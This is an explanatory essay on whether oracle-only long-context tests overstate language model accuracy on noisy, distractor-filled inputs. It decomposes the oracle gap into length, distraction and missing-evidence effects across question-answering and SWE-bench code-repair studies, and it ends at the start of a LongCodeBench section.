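# Do clean, evidence-only tests overestimate how well language models handle long, noisy inputs?

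## What clean and noisy test inputs are, and what the claim says

A long-context test measures how well a language model answers questions about a long text supplied with the question. The text may be a contract, a pile of search results, a code repository or a year of chat messages. Models read text in tokens, which are pieces averaging about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word, by OpenAI's rule of thumb. The context is everything the model receives in one request, and the context window is the most it can accept. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, an overview page for a model released in September 2026, lists a window of one million tokens.

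Most questions can be answered from a small part of a long input. Passages that contain evidence needed for the correct answer are called gold passages, and text that does not help answer the question is called a distractor. Many tests leave out distractors or use filler that is easy to ignore, but deployed systems can rarely avoid distractors or choose easy ones. Critics argue that scores on these clean tests overstate how well models handle the noisy inputs of real use.

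Much of the noise enters through the retriever, a program that picks documents for the model to read. A common one, BM25, ranks documents by the words they share with the question. Embedding retrievers turn the question and each document into lists of numbers and pick the documents whose numbers lie closest. Both kinds miss a great deal when questions are hard. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, assembled 830 difficult web-research questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. With the whole question as the query, BM25's first five results contained 1.2% of the documents that people had marked as evidence, and those of the best embedding retriever 14.5%. (Chen and colleagues keep the word "gold" for documents that contain the final answer. The wider group, which also supports the steps towards it, matters more here, since a model can fail for want of any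 one step.)

### One question in six inputs

*Lost in the Haystack* (Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues, 2025) used a question someone had typed into Google, "Who is playing the halftime show at the 2016 Super Bowl?" The answer is Coldplay, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. A tester can put that question to a model in at least six ways.

| Input | What the model reads with the question |
|---|---|
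| Oracle | The one sentence that names Coldplay |
| Relevant padding | That sentence in its paragraph, plus the four paragraphs on either side |
| Neutral padding | The sentence, plus thousands of tokens of blank space or of one repeated line |
| Random distractors | The sentence among articles on unrelated subjects |
| Hard negatives | The sentence among passages on other halftime shows, such as the one Bruno Mars headlined at Super Bowl XLVIII |
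| Retrieved set | Whatever a retriever returns, which may or may not include the sentence |

The oracle input is named after an imaginary perfect search. It and the two padded inputs below it are clean because nothing in them competes with the evidence. A clean input can therefore be very long.

Relevant padding makes little difference on its own. When Bianchi and colleagues gave models only the gold text for questions like this one, GPT-4o scored 70% with the single sentence and 74% with the long extract, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 86% and 80%. The amount of gold text began to matter once distractors surrounded it. On a set of biomedical questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 96% with the short gold text alone, but 48% when the same text was placed among roughly 20,000 tokens of on-topic passages without the answer. With the long gold text among the same passages, it scored 73%.

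Neutral padding is hard to make, because even blank space can lower a model's score. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested padding on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many school and university subjects. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with the same amount of white space. White space contains no rival answer, but training data may include very little of it.

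### Splitting the oracle gap

The oracle gap is a model's accuracy on oracle inputs minus its accuracy on noisy inputs for the same questions. Neutral padding allows a tester to split it in two:

oracle gap = (oracle − neutral padding) + (neutral padding − distractors of equal length)

The first bracket is the length effect, and the second is the distraction effect. For example, if a model scored 90% on oracle inputs, 84% with neutral padding, and 75% when distractors of the same length replaced the padding, the gap would be 15 points, with six due to length and nine to distraction.

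The two parts always add up to the total difference because the middle score cancels, so the sum does not show that length and distraction act independently. A hard negative might do more harm in an input of 30,000 tokens than in one of 500. The nine points would then include harm that neither length nor distraction causes alone.

Liu designed a task to make this comparison. Each input contains a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model must supply the code. Liu either left the statement on its own or surrounded it with neutral text or competing statements, which had the same form but used randomly drawn nouns. Qwen2.5-1.5B was at least 96% accurate with neutral text from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, but its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% with competing statements. On this evidence, distraction accounts for nearly the whole gap.

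Most of the large drop Liu reports, though, comes from contradictory evidence, which is a narrower problem than irrelevant text. In an average input of 32,000 tokens, about 50 of the competing statements gave the river a different code, and nothing in the text showed which code was right, so even a perfectly attentive reader would have had to guess. In inputs of up to about 2,000 tokens with no such contradiction, the five models in the study scored between 97% and 100%.

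A retrieved set adds a third term, because the evidence may be missing. Suppose that a fifth of the retrieved sets lack it, and that the model still answers 30% of those questions correctly, from memory or by luck, against 75% where the evidence is present. Its accuracy is then 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 30 = 66%, nine points below the score on noisy inputs that always include the evidence. In general:

missing-evidence loss = share of inputs without the evidence × (accuracy with it − accuracy without it)

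This assumes that the questions on which the retriever fails are no harder than the rest, which is often false.

Both quantities in the formula can be large. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call an input sufficient if a reader could give a plausible answer from the information in it. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label inputs by this definition, after checking that it agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 cases. In MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts, 55.4% of the inputs were insufficient. Across their datasets, the leading models still correctly answered 35–62% of the questions with insufficient inputs. Some of these were yes-or-no questions, and in others the model had learned the missing fact in training.

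A gap between oracle and retrieved inputs is therefore poor evidence of distraction unless someone has checked what the retriever found. GPT-4.1 answered 93.49% of the *BrowseComp-Plus* questions when Chen and colleagues gave it all the evidence documents. When it had to search for them, it answered 35.42% with the best embedding retriever and 14.58% with BM25. But its searches found only 37% and 16% of the evidence, respectively, so much of the drop must come from documents the model never saw.

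Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, gave the same models the same questions with no text, the full text, a few retrieved passages, or only the gold passages. The scores are F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. On synthetic questions, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.54 with the full text and 0.98 with retrieved passages. On HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, it scored 0.73 with the full text but only 0.59 with retrieved passages, because the word-matching retriever had dropped some of the supporting facts. Shortening an input removes distractors but can also remove evidence. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) separated these two effects on existing benchmarks and found that plain shortening and shortening that keeps the evidence sometimes led to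 opposite conclusions about whether less text helps.

Xia's synthetic questions also show that the oracle score is not a strict upper limit. Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.90 on the gold passages alone, lower than its score on the retrieved passages. Gold passages taken out of the surrounding text can lose a neighbouring sentence that would have helped.

### Absolute, relative and baseline-adjusted scores

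In the invented example, accuracy falls from 90% to 75%, an absolute drop of 15 points and a relative drop of about 17% (15/90). A weaker model that falls from 30% to 15% also loses 15 points, but its relative drop is 50%. Headlines about models losing a large percentage of their performance usually give the relative drop, which, for the same number of points lost, is larger when the starting score is lower.

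Neither figure takes account of what the model could answer with no text at all. Xia therefore proposes a recovered share:

recovered share = (score − no-text score) / (oracle score − no-text score)

If the invented model answers 30% of the questions from memory, the gold passages raise its score by 60 points, to 90%. A score of 75% keeps 45 of those points, a share of 0.75. If it answers 60% from memory, the gold passages add only 30 points, and the same 15-point gap leaves it with 15 of them, a share of 0.5. It has then lost half of the gain from the gold passages rather than a quarter. The ratio is meaningless where the gold passages do not help, and Xia leaves those groups of questions out.

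Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *100-LongBench*, adjust for a different baseline. Their complaint is that long-context scores mostly reflect how good a model is at the task in general. They estimate its "base ability" as its average score on inputs of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, and then compute for each greater length:

LongScore = (score at that length − base ability) / base ability

To build an input they take an article that the task is about, add others from the same domain or type of task until they reach the desired length, and shuffle the order. For question answering they also discard questions that the model can answer without any text. Four of their results, averaged over eight tasks:

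| Model | Base ability | Average score, 8,000–128,000 tokens | LongScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.1 | 40.7 | −31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4 | 39.8 | −30.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.0 | 36.3 | −17.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.7 | 20.4 | −28.8% |

The ordinary average ranks the models in the same order as base ability. LongScore moves Llama 3.1 8B from third place to first, because that model keeps more of its short-input performance. It also puts the 1B model second, although that model's average on long inputs is about half that of either Qwen model. On these figures, Qwen2.5-14B would still be the better choice for long documents. LongScore is more useful for checking whether a method of extending the context window has worked. Yang and colleagues themselves warn that the score becomes unstable when base ability is low.

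LongScore also differs from the oracle gap in that its baseline includes some distraction, because the short inputs used to measure base ability already contain more than one document. LongScore therefore leaves out any harm done by the first few distractors. That harm could be large: *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) varied the share of hard negatives at a fixed length and found that a small first share caused most of the damage. LongScore doesn't separate the effects of length and distraction either, since longer inputs also contain more distraction.

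### The premises of the claim

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) are among many who have recently made this claim. They write in *Lost in the Noise* that clean benchmarks give a misleading picture of what models can do. The argument runs roughly as follows.

Premise 1: Adding distractors to an input lowers a model's score.

Premise 2: Real inputs contain distractors of the kind that lower scores.

Premise 3: Readers take the clean score as a forecast of performance in real use.

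Conclusion: Clean tests lead readers to expect more of models than models deliver.

Premise 1 is too broad, because both the kind and the number of distractors matter. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that changed only the distractors and kept the input length fixed. All three models scored close to perfect when the distractors were unrelated or came from the same domain as the evidence. When the distractors had the same format as the evidence, scores fell to 88.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, 96.7% for GPT-4.1 and about 85% for Gemma 3 12B, though only Claude's drop was statistically significant. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) reports that one Qwen model did worse as distractors became denser, also at constant length.

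The argument therefore depends on the words "of the kind" in Premise 2. There is decent evidence that hard negatives are common wherever a search engine supplies the text. Chen and colleagues collected theirs by breaking each question into simpler queries and sending them to a Google search service. They ended up with about 76 negatives per question, compared with six evidence documents. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (2024), which draws on case studies of working systems, lists answers that ranked too low to reach the model and answers that reached the model but went unused, typically because the surrounding text was noisy or contradictory. It is less clear how far this applies to a code repository or a chat history. A test could understate the noise in a real system if it uses unrelated filler, or overstate it if it is full of direct contradictions.

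Premise 3 is about readers, who can draw wrong conclusions even from an accurate test. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the technical report on a model of that name, provides an example. Extra training on synthetic long documents raised the model's scores on standard long-context benchmarks. But when the developers put irrelevant documents in front of factual questions, accuracy fell by 30–40% relative to the same questions with no documents. Further training on examples with irrelevant text cut the drop to 10%. The drop is not an oracle gap, because the baseline was the model answering from memory rather than from an oracle input. Still, a reader who had seen only the benchmark scores would have had no reason to expect it.

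Clean scores are useful for measuring whether a model can reason to the answer once it has the evidence, and they are not overestimates when read that way. GPT-4.1 failed on 6.51% of the *BrowseComp-Plus* questions when given all the evidence. Annotators reviewed those failures and confirmed that the documents supported the answers, so the errors came from the model's reasoning. *Chain-of-Memory* (2026) also uses evidence-only inputs, to find out how much of a memory system's error comes from retrieval and how much from the model that reads the retrieved text.

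People who treat clean-test scores as forecasts of performance on noisy inputs can make two mistakes. They can overestimate a model's accuracy, expecting 90% and getting 75%. If every model lost the same 15 points, this would be easy to correct, and the model with the highest clean score would still be the best. They can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a second invented model scores 87% on clean inputs and 80% on noisy ones. It ranks below the first model on the clean test but above it on noisy inputs, and applying the same discount to both clean scores would not correct the order.

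In real results, changes in the gap between models are clearer than reversals in their ranking. On *BrowseComp-Plus*, GPT-4.1 led Qwen3-32B by 10 points when both were given all the evidence, and by 25 when both had to search with the same embedding retriever. The 25-point lead reflects skill at searching as well as resistance to noise. In Xia's synthetic test, Qwen3-14B led Qwen2.5-14B by nine points on the gold passages alone and trailed it by one on the full text. The lead disappeared, but a one-point difference on 200 questions is too small to establish a reversal.

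## Question answering with the gold passages alone and with other passages added

The most direct measurements of the oracle gap come from question answering. Researchers were already running similar tests before ChatGPT existed.

### Early tests with added text

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested sixteen reading systems on 1,000 questions from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They added to each paragraph a sentence that shared many words with the question but did not contradict the correct answer. For example, if a question asked which quarterback played in a certain Super Bowl at age 38, the added sentence might name a different quarterback and a different game. The systems' average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

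F1, the word-overlap score, gives partial credit by combining two fractions:

precision = shared words / words in the model's answer

recall = shared words / words in the correct answer

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the correct answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model answers "Wilhelm Röntgen", precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8, or 80 on a scale of 100. Exact match, a stricter measure, scores this answer 0. F1 also falls when a model puts the right name in a long sentence, so a lower F1 doesn't always mean more wrong answers.

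Distraction accounts for nearly all of the 39-point drop, because the single added sentence barely lengthened the paragraph and left the evidence in place. The questions were still answerable, since human readers scored 89.2 on a version in which the choice of sentence did not depend on the system under test. But Jia and Liang wrote their sentences to fool machines, and few real documents contain sentences so likely to mislead a model. Their experiment shows how much harm a distractor can do, and a typical one may do far less.

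Two years later, *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) reported much better scores on the altered paragraphs from a system built on BERT, an early language model from Google. Most of the improvement came from the system's higher score on ordinary paragraphs, and the system was not much more robust to the added sentences. Scores on a noisy test can therefore rise while the oracle gap barely changes.

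*HotpotQA* (2018) made distractors part of a standard test. Crowd workers read two Wikipedia paragraphs and wrote a question meant to require both. In the "distractor" setting, a model receives these two gold paragraphs mixed with eight others that resemble the question by TF-IDF, a word-matching score that gives more weight to rare words. In the "full wiki" setting, the model must find the evidence in all of Wikipedia.

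Neither setting supplies the gold paragraphs alone, so the official scores do not yield an oracle gap. They also do not allow a clean comparison of the two settings, because each has its own test questions. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) tested a BERT system in both. The system scored 67.08 F1 in the distractor setting and 38.06 when it had to search, but the 29-point drop combines the effects of missing evidence and different distractors. The system read only one paragraph at a time, so its high score in the distractor setting suggests that most of the questions did not need both gold paragraphs.

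### Where the gold passage stands

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment of this kind on modern language models. Liu and colleagues took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and tested each model with no documents, with the one passage that contained the answer, and with 10, 20 or 30 passages including that one. The added passages were the ones from Wikipedia that an embedding retriever ranked as most relevant to the question, excluding any that contained a listed answer. They counted a model's response as correct if it included any of the listed answers.

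They also moved the gold passage to different places in the list. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | No documents | Gold passage only | 20 passages, gold first | 20 passages, worst position | 20 passages, gold last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 88.3 | 75.8 | 53.8 | 63.2 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 83.4 | 68.6 | 52.5 | 55.0 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 81.9 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 56.3 |
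| Claude 1.3 | 48.3 | 76.1 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 60.1 |

Averaged over the five positions tested, the oracle gap ranges from 18 points for Claude 1.3 to 29 for MPT-30B-Instruct. MPT-30B-Instruct also went from leading Claude 1.3 by almost six points on the gold passage alone to trailing it by almost five with 20 passages. With this many questions, the reversal is too large to attribute to chance.

Accuracy usually followed a U-shaped curve, highest when the gold passage came first or last and lowest when it was somewhere in between. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy differed by 22 points between the best and worst positions, and in the worst position the model did slightly worse than with no documents. By Xia's proposed measure, the recovered share, it kept on average only about 15% of the improvement that the gold passage alone had brought. The comparison with no documents is a little unfair, though, because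 the prompt told the models to answer using only the search results, which may have discouraged correct answers from memory.

Liu and colleagues tested several possible causes of the U-shaped curve. To check whether the models had learned to trust the top of a list of search results, they shuffled the distractors, which had been in order of relevance, and told the models that the order was random. The curve remained. They also tried putting the question both before and after the passages, because each token in these models can draw only on the tokens before it, and the question had come last. This made little difference on the real questions, but it solved an artificial task in which the model had to look up a random string among 300 pairs of strings. On that task, the version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a longer context window went from 45.6% in the worst position to 100%. Finding an exact string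 seems to be a different problem from choosing among passages that all look relevant.

The inputs were short by current standards, with 30 passages totaling about 4,400 tokens. The longer-window GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 88.6% with the gold passage alone. Averaged over the gold passage's positions, it scored 67% with 10 passages, 61% with 20 and 57% with 30. Accuracy fell by about 22 points with the first nine distractors and only about 10 more with the next twenty.

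Since the gold passage was always in the input, none of the loss in accuracy came from missing evidence. The design separates the effect of the gold passage's position from the rest of the gap, but it can't show how much of the rest comes from length and how much from distraction, because Liu and colleagues used no neutral padding. When they used random Wikipedia passages as distractors, all the models scored higher but still did worse with the gold passage in the middle.

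Recent models are much less sensitive to position, at least on an easy version of the task. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also used 20 documents and put the gold one in five different positions. In English, the difference between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 (about ten of 500 questions) and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 6.8 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. Most of the models were still slightly more accurate when the gold document was near the beginning or end. Letting a model reason at length before answering made position matter even less.

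However, the other 19 documents in this test were random. *Lost but Not Only in the Middle* tested four models with three types of distractor and found that the position effect changed with the type of distractor and the number of documents, and that accuracy was not always lowest when the gold passage was in the middle. A flat curve is also compatible with a large oracle gap, since a model could lose the same 15 points wherever the gold passage appears. Li and colleagues compared noisy inputs only with one another.

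Gabín, Pérez and Parapar (2026), in *Lost in the Evidence?*, tried to reproduce the earlier findings with current models. The choice of questions was a major source of variation, and a small set could hide or exaggerate the effect of document order. Before testing position again, they therefore worked out how many questions a stable result requires. When they replaced oracle access to the gold documents with a real retriever, the effects of document order and number depended strongly on the model and on retrieval quality, and conclusions from the idealised tests did not always hold. They also re-examined a recent industry study and traced discrepancies to its narrow range of questions and its use of language models as judges.

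*Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) reports a result consistent with this for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model is given retrieved documents with the question. Elaborate methods of arranging passages to suit a model's preferred positions did no better than random shuffling, likely because a retriever ranks some hard negatives as highly as the gold passage, so these negatives often end up in the best positions.

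### Adding distractors in steps

*Bactrainus* (Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) added context in smaller steps than *Lost in the Middle*, which goes from one passage straight to ten. It tested two sizes of Llama 3.1 on the 7,405 development questions of HotpotQA's distractor setting and scored the answers by F1. The models received the question alone, the gold sentences, the full paragraphs containing those sentences, the gold paragraphs plus the two distractors most similar to the question, or all the candidate paragraphs, of which there were nearly always ten.

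| Input | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 29.76 | 41.85 |
| Gold sentences | 74.52 | 80.04 |
| Gold paragraphs | 72.44 | 79.23 |
| Gold paragraphs and two similar distractors | 65.53 | 70.96 |
| All candidates | 57.20 | 58.61 |

The 8B model scores 17.32 points lower with all the candidate paragraphs than with only the gold sentences, and the 70B model scores 21.43 points lower. Adding the rest of the gold paragraphs lowers scores very little. Adding the two similar distractors lowers them by seven to eight points, and adding the remaining candidates, usually six, lowers them by another eight to twelve. On average, each similar distractor therefore lowers scores roughly twice as much as each of the other candidates.

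The larger model loses more, partly because it starts from a higher score. But it also loses more in relative terms, keeping 73% of its gold-sentence score against 77% for the smaller model. The difference widens after subtracting the score each model gets from the question alone. Over that baseline, the gold sentences raise the 8B model's score by 45 points and the 70B model's by only 38. When the models read all the candidates, the 8B model keeps 61% of its gain and the 70B model keeps 44%.

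The larger model scores higher on every input in the table, but its advantage shrinks from 5.5 points on gold sentences to 1.4 on the full set of candidates. Comparing the two models only on gold sentences would therefore overstate the benefit of the extra size about fourfold. Exact-match scores also fall, by 14.90 and 19.10 points, so partial credit does not explain the pattern. Both models come from one family, so these results do not establish that larger models are generally more distractible.

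The drop also varied somewhat by question type. The 8B model lost 18 points on "bridge" questions, where it must first identify an intermediate person or thing, and nearly 14 on questions that compare two things.

As in *Lost in the Middle*, the input always contains the evidence, and there is no comparison with neutral padding to separate the effect of length from that of distraction. However, ten Wikipedia paragraphs fill only a tiny part of either model's context window, so length is unlikely to explain most of the loss.

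Barati and colleagues also showed that most of the loss is avoidable on this dataset. They trained copies of the 8B model to pick out the relevant paragraphs, then the relevant sentences, and passed those sentences to a 70B model trained to answer HotpotQA questions. This system scored 89.01 F1, one point below the 90.01 that the same 70B model scored when given the gold sentences. Even the small model can apparently tell the gold paragraphs from the distractors when that is its only task. However, the training questions had the same kind of distractors as the test questions, so such a filter might do worse on other kinds of noise.

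In *Progressive Multimodal Search and Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Visual Question Answering*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check with pictures. Their questions, from the Encyclopedic-VQA dataset, ask for a fact that the accompanying photograph doesn't show, such as what the pictured sea star eats. Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads both images and text, answered 86.6% correctly when given the section of text containing the answer. Adding ten retrieved image-text pairs lowered its accuracy to 78.7%. Adding text from a web search lowered it further to 72.5%, and ten more pairs lowered it to 64.3%. Choi and colleagues suggest that pictures of similar-looking things led the model to misidentify what was in the photograph.

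The oracle text was in every input, so missing evidence did not cause this 22-point gap either. But each step made the input longer and added a different mixture of pictures and text, so the experiment can't show how much of the loss came from the pictures, the web text or the length.

### The same length, divided among more documents

In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) held input length fixed. They used 2,417 questions from MuSiQue, each with 20 Wikipedia passages. Two to four of the passages support the answer, and the rest are on related topics. For example, one question asks for the average summer temperature in the state that hosted the 1904 Olympics. The model needs one passage to learn that the games took place in St. Louis, another to learn that St. Louis is in Missouri, and a third to find the temperature.

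Levy and colleagues removed distractors in stages, going from 20 passages to 15, 10 and 8, and finally to the supporting passages alone. Each time, they extended the remaining passages with neighbouring text from the same Wikipedia articles to keep the total length the same, and they kept the supporting information in roughly the same positions. If length were the only difficulty, the scores should have stayed the same.

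Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 generally scored 5–10% better with fewer documents, though the effect was weaker in the smaller version of each model. Qwen2 did about equally well regardless of the number of documents, and slightly better with 8 or 10. This is fairly good evidence that having many separate documents makes the task harder, apart from the effect of their length, but the result does not hold for every model.

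The text that replaced the distractors came from the same articles as the remaining passages, so it could also be distracting. The 5–10% is therefore only the additional harm from spreading the unneeded text over more documents, not the whole distraction effect.

Models scored clearly higher on a much shorter input containing only the supporting passages than on any of the full-length versions. Going from this oracle input to the lengthened passages adds both length and distracting text, so the drop in scores combines the two effects. Oracle scores ranged from 0.19 F1 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.61 for Qwen2 72B. Without any documents, no model exceeded 0.05, so memory contributed almost nothing. In *Lost in the Middle*, by contrast, GPT-3.5-Turbo could answer more than half the questions without documents. The low oracle scores mean that many errors on these questions are not caused by noise.

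When Levy and colleagues used random, unrelated Wikipedia passages as distractors, the result reversed, and the large models improved as the number of documents rose. Because the input length was fixed, each added random passage replaced text from the articles that contained the supporting passages. Unrelated text was apparently easier to ignore than more text on the same subject.

Repantis and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, used a matched comparison to separate the effect of competing passages from that of context length. They also found an effect of competition that length did not explain. It was clearer in F1 and in whether the output included the answer than in exact match, and it varied with snippet length.

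### When a retriever chooses the passages

Liu and colleagues also ran a test with a real retriever, which did not always find the answer. As more passages were supplied, accuracy levelled off long before the retriever stopped finding more answers. Supplying 50 passages instead of 20 raised accuracy by about 1.5 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and one point for Claude 1.3.

Choi and colleagues saw the same thing in their full system, which searches for its own evidence. When they raised the number of image-text pairs it retrieved at each step from 10 to 20, the system found the right evidence for 72.8% of questions, up from 67.3%, but accuracy with Qwen3-VL-8B barely changed, going from 46.4% to 46.3%. The extra distractors may have cancelled the benefit of the extra evidence, or the model may have been unable to use that evidence for some other reason.

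Splitting the questions by whether the retriever succeeded is more informative. *VELD-QA* (2026), a test on long documents that models read as page images, compares answers from the gold pages with answers from a retriever's top three pages. Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 35–39 points lower with the retrieved pages when a gold page was missing from them, but only 1.9–4.2 points lower when all the gold pages were included. Missing evidence therefore caused nearly all the harm for these models.

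The same split gave a very different result for two older models. With every gold page present, Gemini 2.5 Pro still lost 19.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash 25.9, which made up 83–88% of their total gaps. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it. The extra pages probably caused the loss, because the prompt and image resolution were the same in both conditions and the gap vanished on single-page chart questions, where both conditions supplied the same page. Without neutral pages for comparison, the effect of the extra pages' length can't be separated from that of their content, but length is unlikely to have had much effect in an input of three pages.

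## Code repair when the right files are supplied: SWE-bench and LongCodeBench

Programming offers a harder version of the same comparison. A program's source code is kept in a repository, a collection of files that can total millions of tokens, while the lines responsible for a fault may fill less than a page. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests models on 2,294 issues (bug reports and feature requests) that human developers had already resolved in 12 popular Python repositories. The model reads the issue and some of the code, then writes a patch, which lists the lines to remove and add. A program applies the patch and runs tests that the model has not seen. At least one of these tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, and most of the others check that existing features still work. The issue counts as resolved only if every test passes.

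The average repository had 3,010 files and 438,000 lines, not counting tests, while the average human fix changed 33 lines in 1.7 files. Whole repositories did not fit in a context window, so Jimenez and colleagues had to choose which files to supply. Their "oracle" inputs contained the files that the human fix changed. Their BM25 inputs contained the files that best matched the words of the issue, up to a limit of 13,000, 27,000 or 50,000 tokens. They also cut the oracle files down to the changed lines and the 15 lines on each side. The table gives the percentage of issues each model resolved in 2023, using its best result for BM25.

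| Model | BM25 files | Oracle files | Oracle files, edited regions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.96 | 4.80 | 5.93 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 1.09 |
| SWE-Llama 13B | 0.70 | 3.97 | – |
| SWE-Llama 7B | 0.70 | 3.01 | – |

Claude 2 resolved 110 issues when given the oracle files and about 45 when given the BM25 files, a relative drop of 59%. The SWE-Llama models had a larger relative drop, but Jimenez and colleagues had trained them on oracle files, where it is correct to edit every file in the input. Most BM25 files need no change, so training on clean inputs probably explains part of the SWE-Llama drop.

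Trimming the oracle files helped Claude 2 resolve about 26 more issues, which suggests that even the right files contain distracting code. But the trimming also showed the model where to make the change, and it let Claude 2 attempt 2,242 issues rather than 2,138, presumably because more inputs fit in its context window.

### Missing files

Longer BM25 inputs contained more of the right files, yet Claude 2 resolved fewer issues with them. All figures are percentages of issues.

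| BM25 limit | Resolved by Claude 2 | All oracle files found | No oracle file found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 tokens | 1.96 | 26.09 | 65.23 |
| 27,000 tokens | 1.87 | 39.83 | 48.73 |
| 50,000 tokens | 1.22 | 45.90 | 41.62 |

The longest inputs included more oracle files than the shortest, yet the number of resolved issues was lower, at about 28 compared with 45. The added code must have hurt performance more than the extra oracle files helped, but we can't tell from these figures whether its length or its content caused this.

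At 27,000 tokens, BM25 missed every oracle file in almost half of the cases, so the gap between BM25 and oracle inputs mixes distraction with missing evidence. A tester can start to separate them by grouping the issues according to whether BM25 found the files. Suppose that it finds all of them for 50 of 100 issues and none for the other 50, and that a model resolves the following numbers:

| Issues | Oracle input | BM25 input | Loss |
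|---|---|---|---|
| 50 with files found | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| 50 with files missed | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| All 100 | 50 | 28 | 22 |

Where BM25 found the files, both inputs contain the evidence, so the six lost fixes come from the added code. Where BM25 missed them, the 16 lost fixes could come from both missing files and added code, because the model might have failed on some of these issues even if the right files had been included alongside the others. To separate the two causes, the tester adds the missing files to those 50 BM25 inputs and runs the model again. If it resolves 15 issues, added code accounts for five of the 16 lost fixes and missing files for 11. Over all 100 issues, each cause then accounts for 11 of the 22 points lost.

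Comparing only the two BM25 scores overestimates the effect of missing evidence, because the issues on which BM25 failed were harder even with oracle inputs. The model resolves 48% of the issues when the files are present and 8% when they are absent, so the simpler missing-evidence formula gives 0.5 × (48 − 8) = 20 points.

Adkins and Trapaidze (2026) grouped real cases in a similar way in *The Recall Trap*. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol 12 retrieved snippets, each from a different file, and one attempt at each issue in SWE-bench Verified, a 500-issue subset of SWE-bench.

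| What the snippets contained | Issues | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| No snippet from the right file | 60 | 15.0% |
| The right file, but not the lines to change | 359 | 37.3% |
| All the lines to change | 78 | 67.9% |

The retriever found the right file in 88% of cases, but its snippets included all the lines to change in only 16%, so counting files alone would overstate how often the evidence was present. Cases with and without all the lines may also differ in difficulty, since a snippet is more likely to cover a small fix than a large one.

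When Adkins and Trapaidze allowed several snippets per file, the inputs covered about five files instead of 12. The right file was present in 80.6% of cases, down from 87.8%, but GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 46.8% of the issues, up from 39.2%. The model saw more of the relevant code and fewer unrelated files, and the experiment can't show which of these helped. With BM25 as the retriever, the same change lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.0%.

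*Skip the Compressor* (Yang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original comparison with recent models on 300 issues from 2025 and 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 8.7% of the issues when given only the issue text, 34.3% with BM25 files, and 49.3% with the files that the human fix had changed. Claude Opus 5 resolved 13.0%, 34.0% and 46.3%. Scores with BM25 files were 15 and 12 points lower than with the files from the human fix, compared with a gap of three points for Claude 2. The relative drops were 30% and 27%, about half the size of Claude 2's.

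Missing evidence could explain most of GPT-5.6 Sol's 15-point gap between oracle and BM25 inputs. BM25 supplied none of the files to edit for 29.2% of the issues, and supplying the right files raised the score by 40.6 points over the issue text alone. If the model lost all of that gain whenever BM25 found none of the files, its score would fall by 0.292 × 40.6, or about 12 points. This estimate is rough because it assumes that all the issues were equally difficult, but it leaves only three points for distraction and for issues where BM25 found some of the files. Length does not explain the gap, because the BM25 inputs averaged 12,900 tokens and the oracle inputs 12,200.

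Yang and colleagues also let each model name the files it expected to change, then added related code such as definitions and callers. Claude Opus 5 resolved 46.7% of the issues this way, about the same as with the oracle files, although the inputs averaged 27,100 tokens instead of 12,200. Evidently, adding well-chosen code does not always hurt performance.

Supplying the right files may help little if the repair itself is too hard. On the mobile apps in *MobileDev-Bench* (2026), no model resolved more than 5.69% of the issues with oracle files. The oracle gap there therefore cannot exceed 5.69 percentage points, however noisy the alternative input, though it could still be large in relative terms.

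### LongCodeBench: the right files among random ones

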